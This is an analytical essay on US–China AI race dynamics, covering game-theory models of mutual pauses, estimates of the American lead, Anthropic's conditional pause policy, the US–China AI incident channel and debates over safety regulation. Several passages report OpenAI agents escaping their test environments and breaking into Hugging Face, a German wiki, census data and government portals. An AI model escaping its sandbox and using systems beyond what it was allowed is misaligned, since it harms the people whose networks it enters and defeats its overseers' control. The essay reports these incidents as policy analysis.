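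An accurate estimate of the lead can strengthen or undermine a mutual pause. Suppose two states think they are level and then learn that one leads by 0.2. If C is 5, a mutual pause becomes the only stable outcome, since the leader no longer needs to race in self-defence. If C is 3, a mutual pause is no longer stable, because the state that is behind now prefers to race while the leader pauses. More uncertainty about who would win makes pausing easier. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the minimum C at which two level states can both pause from about 1.6 to 0.8.

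That uncertainty is about the technology. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the size of the lead would also make a pause easier to keep, but they have not modelled it. They cite Armstrong and colleagues for the idea, whose results depend on the enmity between teams and on µ, which sets how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety.

The argument for a pause also depends on officials perceiving C as high. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived C is rising, and cite open letters, polls, safety summits and President Biden's executive order of 2023. President Trump has since revoked that order, so at least one of their signs now suggests the opposite. The 15% risk is their reading of expert surveys whose answers varied widely. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban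 on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. These are reasons to be careful with the claim that a pause is getting closer, though they don't affect the algebra.

### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Most of the models so far let each side choose only once. In a real race, each side can watch the other and respond, so it matters how quickly a government would notice that its rival had slowed or sped up. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Beyond a certain point, each would rather stop if the other did too.

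If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race ends by that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground for a long time before its rival reacts. Each firm's best response to the other can then be to race forever, which makes a disaster eventually certain.

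Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. If the firms have little trust that the other would stop, both race until disaster. If they have a lot of trust, an endless race between two firms willing to stop becomes very unlikely. At intermediate levels of trust, both may stop at once or race forever, and somewhat faster detection can make things worse because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Detection has to become faster still before stopping first is worthwhile again.

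Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is closer to what AI executives called for in September 2026. In its model, firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of that research. Suppose safety research moves half as fast as unrestrained development, and both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced side by side. Slowing down to keep pace with safety research would halve that growth to 5%, so the firms do better by slowing down only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 5% a year.

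Pacing gets harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they release them. A firm that breaks the understanding can then build a larger lead before its rival finds out, so it gains more by cheating. A long delay before release therefore makes a foreign lead harder to estimate and mutual restraint harder to keep.

This complicates Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion that teams with strong capabilities or high enmity might do better to keep what they know secret. They acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy could make it harder to build trust. Their advice may be right if no agreement is possible, but secrecy could prevent an agreement that would otherwise be possible. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms, though they think their results may apply to the United States and China. In their model, firms also know exactly how dangerous each level of technology is, while governments disagree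 about that as much as they do about the lead.

### What players do in simulated races

A few researchers have studied how people behave in a race, rather than modelling what they should do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This fits the models fairly well, since the team that is behind in them always chooses less safety than the leader when both sides know both capabilities. But the participants were playing a simplified game with no national interests at stake.

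Intelligence Rising is a more elaborate exercise in which teams play governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Company teams often stressed safety when they talked to governments but gave it low priority in private. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Governments usually had to impose cooperation, and players often deceived each other even after they had agreed to slow down.

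Stealing models or research secrets was one of the most common moves in all the games. If real governments behave similarly, a leader can't count on controlling what its rival knows. The facilitators also came to think that good outcomes often required an agreement that let both democratic and undemocratic governments keep their autonomy. In the models' terms, such an agreement would lower enmity because the loser would have less to fear.

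These findings help identify what could go wrong, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is. They come from the recollections of three senior facilitators, although an independent person led the interviews. The game's designers wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and its rules put players in a race from the start. A typical game lasted four or five hours, while a real government would have months to consult experts and change its mind. The facilitators did not compare games in which players knew their rivals' progress with games in which they didn't. That comparison would be cheap to run and would directly test the main point on which the models differ.

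### When to be open about progress

Openness is most likely to calm a race when one side overestimates its rival. If American officials believe a Chinese laboratory is a month behind when it is actually eight months behind, showing them the truth would remove a reason to rush. The Chinese government might still prefer to look strong, as Khrushchev did. Openness could also reduce the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues warn that, because AI capabilities are so hard to measure, two governments could each enter a crisis believing they had the advantage.

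Accurate information about a rival's progress is most likely to intensify a race when the two sides really are close, they are bitter rivals, and both think a small advantage will be decisive. In that case, publishing a precise estimate of a two-week lead would be a bad idea without an agreement to slow down. Predictions that the race is nearly over can have a similar effect, because both sides come to believe that cutting corners now will decide the outcome.

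The effect of openness also depends on what the sides disclose. Benchmark scores show a rival how close it is. Accident reports show it how dangerous the technology is, which raises C without changing the lead. Evidence that a laboratory has stopped a training run shows it that restraint is possible. Governments that can't agree to share benchmark scores may still be able to share accident reports and evidence of stopped training runs.

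A leader can also offer its rival something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it, depending on the size of the lead, so the two sides would need a reasonable estimate of the lead before negotiating one.

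### The US–China channel

The United States and China agreed to a limited exchange on AI when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The White House announced on 25 September that they would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi, by contrast, spoke of keeping AI under human control.

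*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost the same. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next exchange would take place "by November", while the Chinese call them the AI Dialogue and said "in November". More importantly, the White House did not say when the communication channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

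In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said each government would first need a domestic rule requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can only pass on incidents it knows about. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to share, and probably appoint technical staff to handle the messages. Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

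Progress since then has been modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and that the countries "are establishing" the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. His wording suggests that the channel was not yet working nearly seven weeks after the summit. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, but did not say whether the exchange planned for November had taken place.

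Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the summit might already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In most of the models, that belief makes restraint difficult. McGuire still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence in each other.

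An incident channel is a sensible place to start because its messages are mainly about danger, but they can also reveal capability. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a full account of the break-in would show Chinese engineers what the agent could do and perhaps how to build one. A first message could instead cover which systems were affected and how to recognise the agent and shut it out. Triolo warned that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

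Exchanging test methods is riskier. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety work can speed up a rival's AI development, reveal secrets, or give a hostile government a chance to do harm. A realistic test of whether a model could attack a country's power grid, for example, might require detailed knowledge of that grid. Methods for keeping an agent inside a test network would be safer to share because they reveal little about who is ahead. Both countries need them, as the escape of nearly 700 OpenAI agents during a test in July showed.

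The channel would not let either government check whether the other had slowed down, so it could not by itself support an agreement on pacing, but it might help with trust. If a Chinese laboratory stopped a training run after an accident and Beijing reported this through the channel, American officials would have some evidence that a Chinese developer was willing to stop, though they would still need a way to confirm that the run had ended.

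## How much delay a lead can pay for

A country that is ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind, and it could use that time to work on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks AI companies to do this. He says that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and have outside evaluators confirm that they did, but that they needn't halt training. He proposes three steps. First, evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the access of an employee, which Anthropic has promised to allow whatever other companies do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the speed of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

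The lead matters most for the second step. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei writes that pacing in democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He expects Chinese projects to pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than that lead.

Amodei has a stake in the answer, since a slowdown that applied to everyone might suit the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and questions whether the industry should set its own pace. But Amodei's claim about the lead is mostly arithmetic, so anyone can check it.

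### A promise to pause while ahead

Anthropic had already made its pauses depend on having a lead. Its earlier safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced that commitment with conditional ones.

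The main condition is that Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. A highly capable model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic then requires a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay development and release as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

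The clause doesn't specify how many months are significant, and according to the policy, Anthropic will often lack the information to know whether the condition holds. The clause also counts every competitor, so an eight-month lead over China would not trigger it if OpenAI were two weeks behind. Anthropic makes a second promise that if all the competitors near that level have strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay until it can. Neither promise applies when a competitor without strong safety measures is close behind.

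Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change, says the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that this was Anthropic's fault. One critic in the comments called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that the original could simply have stated the condition. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The critic still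 has a point, since freedom to pause is much weaker than a promise to pause. Whether Anthropic's reason for the change is good enough depends on how soon someone else would overtake it during a pause.

### Spending eight months

Suppose that the leader's true lag over its rival is eight months, that both advance at the same speed, and that the rival doesn't depend on the leader. If the leader stops completely, the rival draws level after eight months. If the leader runs at half speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, so the rival needs 16 months. In those 16 months the leader makes eight months' worth of progress, so it has again gained eight months of delay. If L is the lead and r is the leader's speed as a share of normal:

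time to parity = L/(1 − r)

delay gained by then = L

The leader can choose how quickly to spend the lead, but not how much delay it buys.

Parity is a sensible limit on delay even for someone who doesn't care which country wins. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead of its rival and, at full speed, ten months from building a dangerous system. If the leader first stops for eight months, both countries build the system in 18 months. If the leader stops for a year instead, the rival still builds it in 18 months, so the extra four months don't postpone the danger.

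A gentle slowdown can also leave part of the lead unused. If the dangerous system is only six months away, a leader at half speed reaches it in 12 months, a delay of six months, while a full stop would delay it by eight. Amodei worries about a similar timeline. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

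He hopes that slowing down could allow "an extra year or two" for safety research. On these assumptions, an eight-month lead can't provide even one extra year, whatever speed the leader chooses. That would require a longer lead, an agreement with China, or a rival that slows down when the leader does.

Eight months of delay may be more useful at one time than at another. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study. By that reasoning, researchers would learn more from a pause just short of the dangerous level than from a pause today. Anthropic's clause saves the lead for about that point. But in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by copying or stealing models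 and research secrets. He sees this as a reason to slow down sooner and use the time to improve security.

### When the rival follows the leader

A rival that copies will slow down when the leader does. If half of its progress comes from copying, and the copying ends on the day the leader stops, the rival drops to half speed and needs 16 months to close the eight-month gap. If the leader instead slows to half speed, the rival runs at three-quarters speed and catches up after 32 months. Either way, the leader gains 16 months of delay. In general, a lead of L months allows a delay of L/(1 − c) months, where c is the share of the rival's progress that comes from copying. On this assumption, an eight-month lead is enough for Amodei's extra year.

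There is some evidence that following American companies cuts China's lag by about half. ChinaTalk estimates that China, now six or seven months behind, would otherwise be 13 or 14 months behind. It relies on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which calculated that the leading American laboratories' computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months and that distillation halves that lead. The evidence for the effect of distillation is thin, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, because Chinese laboratories can also buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of what American ones paid months earlier.

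These estimates measure China's lag rather than its speed, but they support the same conclusion. Working alone, Chinese companies would reach today's American level 13 or 14 months after the Americans did.

Still, 16 months is probably too high. When the leader stops, the rival can keep copying from models that it can already query but has not yet caught up with. If copying lets it cover half the gap at full speed, that half takes four months and the other half takes eight, so the stop lasts 12 months. In Gan's model, where copying fades as the gap narrows, the stop lasts about 11 months.

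The rival may also speed up again once it has copied everything available, because it could move the engineers and chips it used for copying to its own research. If that brought it back to full speed, the last four months of progress would take four months, and the pause would last only eight months after all. A government planning a pause could reasonably hope for 11 or 12 months, but it would be rash to depend on 16.

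### What uncertainty costs

A real government would not know that the lead was eight months. Take the range from the worked example of an intelligence estimate, where errors in testing and unknown release delays gave a standard deviation of 3.5 months. If the leader stops for the full eight months, with equal speeds and no copying, it has only a 50% chance of still being ahead at the end. On a bell curve, there is a 90% chance that the true lead is no more than 1.28 standard deviations below the central estimate. The longest stop that keeps a 90% chance of staying ahead is therefore:

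8 − 1.28 × 3.5 ≈ 3.5 months

More than half of the estimated lead can't be used for delay because it may not exist. The table shows the longest complete pause in development, in months, for different levels of caution and standard deviations of the lead estimate.

| Chance of still being ahead | 3.5 months | 2 months | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 80% | 5.1 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
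| 99% | none | 3.3 | 5.7 |

Better intelligence can therefore allow a longer pause for safety work without changing the true lead. At 90% confidence, cutting the standard deviation of the lead estimate from 3.5 months to two adds nearly two months to the pause. A government would otherwise have to lengthen the lead itself by the same amount, perhaps through tighter export controls.

The improvement would be hard, though, because the agencies would have to eliminate two of the three errors behind the 3.5 figure. Better benchmarks alone would lengthen the pause by less than a month.

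New evidence may also shorten the pause a government can take. If it showed that the lead was probably five months, with a standard deviation of two, the government would have to cut the pause to about 2.4 months to keep the risk of losing the lead at the 10% it had accepted. It would still be better off knowing this, since a pause of 3.5 months would then carry a 23% risk.

The leader could leave the length of its pause open and restart when the rival's releases came close to matching its own models, but it would find out late. If the rival held its models for two months before release and testing them took another month, the leader would learn that it had lost its lead three months after losing it.

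### What safety rules cost

Most safety rules would not stop anyone from training models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for binding American rules with four main parts. Outside bodies would test large models for the risks of hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed, and companies would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. A company can write reports and improve its security while training continues. Testing may delay a release, but research on the next model can continue in the meantime.

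The table compares such rules with a pause, assuming that the true lead is eight months, both sides normally progress at the same speed, and neither copies the other. The rules and the delays they cause are illustrative.

| Measure | Leader's speed | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks of testing before each release; training continues | 100% | indefinitely |
| Reports and audits that take 2% of a laboratory's effort | 98% | 33 years |
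| Training stops for four weeks in every six months | 85% | about 4 years |
| Research compute cut by half | about 70% | about 27 months |
| Half speed | 50% | 16 months |
| Full stop | 0% | 8 months |

A fixed testing period shortens the public lead only once, because the delay doesn't grow with each new model. ChinaTalk expects that longer release delays would roughly preserve the true lead and might widen it, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from each model.

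The 2% comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which guesses that concrete safety demands would affect the race by 1–2%. It compares this with America's tenfold advantage in compute, which a 2% loss would reduce to 9.8 times. The essay argues for a position and its figure is rough, but the conclusion would hold even if the effect were 10%, because the lead would still last nearly seven years.

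The 70% comes from an estimate by Parrack, who thinks a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, and that at equal capability this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast. His figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If cuts work the same way, a laboratory that lost half its research compute would keep about 70% of its speed, and one that lost about three-quarters would keep half.

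Few measurements of delays from 2026 exist. Parrack reported in October that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by "weeks to months". That range is too vague to use in a formula, and it includes failed runs, which are not delays caused by safety measures. The delays resulted from the company's own setbacks, after its agents had escaped their test environments, and no safety law imposed them. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might not slow progress overall if it avoided such setbacks. If setbacks delayed a laboratory by two months a year, a rule that slowed it by one month a year would cause no net delay if it prevented half of that lost time. Nobody knows how many of OpenAI's setbacks a slower pace would have prevented, so the example supports counting both the delays that safety rules cause and those they prevent, but it doesn't show that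 the rules cause no net delay.

Anthropic's record is no easier to convert into months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi, who quotes this claim in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't. But a commercial lead is a lead in customers, mostly over other American companies, so losing some of it need not bring China any closer.

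### Whether to stop at parity

In the calculations so far, a pause must end at parity, but Amodei would end it sooner. Qian quotes him as wanting the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". Anthropic has likewise argued that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI.

A government may want to keep a margin because a laboratory takes time to restart, the rival may have a better model than it has shown, and network defenders would like to have a new model before attackers get an equally capable one. But keeping three months in reserve would cut the possible delay from eight months to five, or from 3.5 months to half a month for a cautious government. President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", reported in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), would make it hard to justify giving up any of the lead.

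Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a small lead is worth so much. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too.

Parrack gives a more specific reason to tolerate parity. By his count, the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, so it could run about nine times as many copies of an equally good model. It could also recover a lost lead. A laboratory progressing 1.9 times as fast as its rival would build a lead worth eight months of the rival's progress in about nine months.

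Recovery might be slower than that, because the American advantage in compute has so far produced a lead of only several months. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips in one project while American companies compete with each other. Being a few months behind would be much more dangerous if AI were already doing most AI research, so falling briefly behind is easier to defend now than it would be later.

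Another objection to the parity limit is that an unsafe system may harm its owner first. Parrack writes that over the summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, took over a German wiki to use as a message board, took American census data with access keys they found online, and got into a Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia. The targets he names are in the United States or allied countries. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

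This is a good reason not to count an unsafe system as a win, but a rival building one is still a concern, because agents that escape from a Chinese laboratory could also attack American networks.

How long to pause therefore depends partly on how much worse a catastrophe would be than falling briefly behind. With the 3.5-month standard deviation, extending a full stop from 3.5 months to eight raises the chance of falling behind from 10% to 50%. If a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as falling behind, the longer stop is worthwhile as long as the extra safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. If a catastrophe would be only twice as bad, the work would have to lower that chance by more than 20 points.

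## Using a close rival as an argument against safety rules

A country with a small lead can delay only briefly without losing it, so people who oppose safety rules often point out how close China is. David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, did this in June when he argued against "an FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models before release as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026).

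His remark counts against a particular rule only if four premises are true:

1. The rival is close.
2. The rule would cost a decisive part of the lead.
3. The rival will not slow down too.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats the four as independent, should be only 41% sure that all of them are true. People in public debate usually give a figure for the first premise and assume the other three are true.

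### What each premise needs

A witness who argues that a rival is close needs an estimate of the true lag that includes unreleased models and gives a range. The figures people quote are usually weaker than that. In July 2026 a technology executive told NDTV that what took ten months now takes four, and that soon there would be no gap. He had compared the top of UK AISI's old estimate of the lag in hacking, six to ten months, with the bottom of its new one, four to seven months. The top of the range fell from ten months to seven.

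Still, most published estimates of the gap in months are well under a year, so this premise is the easiest to defend. It is less clear that closeness at the frontier is what matters. In a Daily Wire opinion piece, *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*, Nathan Leamer of the advocacy group Build American AI argues that the real Chinese threat is cheap AI that is good enough for most businesses. If he is right, a rule that covers only the most powerful models would have little effect on that contest.

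The second premise needs evidence of how much delay a rule causes. On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order that would have let companies submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Twelve days later he signed a version that changed the 90 days to 30. Both versions were voluntary. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports that Sacks welcomed the change because laboratories could now comply "without delaying new model releases". By his account, a month of government testing causes no delay, presumably because laboratories already spend about that long preparing a release. The 90-day version would have delayed releases by about two months, but training would have continued in the meantime.

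Rules may also affect the lead much less than other factors do. Sheehan (2026) points out in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China regulated its own companies heavily while they were catching up. He thinks money, researchers and computing power matter far more than regulation.

*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes press reports that Sacks objected to voluntary testing, telling Trump that it would become a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could make it mandatory. Another objection is that investors may value a laboratory less if the government can hold back its most valuable product. The laboratory would then have less money for chips, so a rule on releases could also slow training. This is plausible, but it needs evidence that investment fell. In *AI access fight divides Trump's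 tech allies* (Axios, 2026), Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, says that he supports clear regulation and that the difficulty is building "when there's a moving target". His complaint is a better argument for a settled law than for no law.

On the third premise, Sacks said that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". American regulators can't stop a Chinese company from releasing an open-weight model. But Chinese labs learn a good deal from American ones, so they would probably lose some speed if the Americans slowed down, even if they didn't want to. They might also choose to slow down. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, hopes that Chinese developers will reach the same conclusion he did, and thinks it should be easy to cooperate on slowing down.

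Hope is weak evidence, and President Xi's public statements add little to it. He called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation" while urging countries to share open-source AI, which would spread it faster, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But the American government has done little to find out what China would accept. Trump said in September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, Cybernews reported. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). If neither government offers to slow down, the third premise will be true partly because nobody tested it.

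The fourth premise requires comparing two harms, and speakers explain it less than the others. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that losing the American edge "would be a national security threat", without saying how. Sacks was more specific in 2025. He said in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* that the United States will have won if, in five years, about 80% of the world uses American AI technology, and lost if the Chinese chipmaker Huawei has 80% of the market. By that definition, delaying one model by a month could hardly lose the race. Sacks put Nvidia about two years ahead of Huawei in chips, and testing models before release would not change that lead.

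A defender of the argument could reply that the best models are becoming weapons, and that a country would not want its rival to have them first. Sacks described Anthropic's Mythos as being "at the level of a cyber weapon". But models that powerful also make it more dangerous to release an American model without testing it. Trump's administration acted on that danger in June 2026, when it asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 and forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These officials also wanted to beat China, but they decided that some delay was worth it. Sacks warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

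### Three debates before 2026

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep a way to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them if a model caused a disaster. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that federal rules would do more to keep the United States ahead. Other opponents said that if American companies stopped releasing open-weight models, developers would turn to Chinese ones. Elon Musk supported the bill, although Kahn reports that in May 2026 Musk lobbied Trump against the much milder voluntary tests.

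Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 without estimating the US lead over China. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and objected that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report serious incidents. By then DeepSeek had released R1 and most people thought China was much closer, which suggests that the rival's closeness was not the deciding factor.

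In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz said that a patchwork of state rules would help China. In June, while senators were considering the bill, Sacks told a conference in Washington that Chinese models were "maybe three to six months" behind. According to PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*, he also played down the need to regulate American chips that smugglers might divert. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Many senators wanted to keep state laws that protect children, and some Republicans disliked overriding the states at all. They could agree with Sacks about China and still vote to remove the moratorium,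 because his estimate did not show that those state laws would reduce the American lead by much.

Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 presented AI as a race with foreign adversaries and state regulation as an obstacle to winning it, again without estimating the lead. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

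The results have been mixed. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI had sued but before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, had asked for a veto.

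### Kimi K3 and after

Sacks responded to Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released it. He called it "concerning" that K3 came first in a ranking for programming web pages, and blamed politicians for banning data centres, adding state regulations and asking for federal agencies to approve models in advance. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) suggests that he was answering Anthropic's proposal, five weeks earlier, to let the government block unsafe models. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the end of his post, which warned that otherwise "we'll watch our lead evaporate". The article also reports that Moonshot itself placed K3 behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

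The rule that worried Sacks most did not exist, so it can't have helped K3 catch up. Others explained the release differently. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus compared the trillion dollars American companies were spending with China's much smaller spending. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus accepted that China was closing the gap but denied that too much American regulation was the reason.

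Sacks's post was mainly a forecast, and K3 could be good evidence that future rules would do more harm, even if past rules had done none. But his argument would still need an estimate of how much a month of testing would slow American laboratories, and he didn't give one.

In September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way." He accepted that some regulation was necessary but didn't specify any, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces". In October, he left the question of the government's role to his Super Intelligence Force.

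Voters seem less persuaded by this argument than Trump is. In a May 2026 poll cited by Kahn, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns for such rules, and the question didn't ask whether people would still want testing if it reduced the US lead. In a November exit poll, though, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

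*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The main bill on frontier developers is the FRONTIER Act, which covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand, but her Republican co-author had not agreed. Whatever voters think of the AI race, Trump's view of it still matters, because if he vetoed the bill, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

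Supporters of rules also want to keep the American lead. The House's new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus wants to reduce AI's dangers without giving up that lead. The dispute in Congress is increasingly about which level of government should write the rules. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised a proposal to override state laws for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia was arguing that states must be free to act because AI progresses so quickly, while opponents of rules use the same speed to argue that the country can't risk delay.

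### The same conclusion from different figures

Officials and executives have given very different figures for the American lead, often while asking for something.

| Speaker | Date | American lead | What the speaker wanted or was defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | early 2025 | 3 to 6 months | more chips and data centres; companies that concentrate on competing |
| Sacks | June 2025 | 3 to 6 months | looser controls on chip exports |
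| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2025 | "nanoseconds" | permission to sell advanced chips to China |
| Trump | January 2026 | "by a lot" | his record, including lighter regulation |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | 6 months | no particular rule |
| Sacks | June 2026 | 6 to 9 months | no approval system for models |
| Ro Khanna, Democratic congressman | August 2026 | possibly 3 to 6 months | more government testing of Chinese models |

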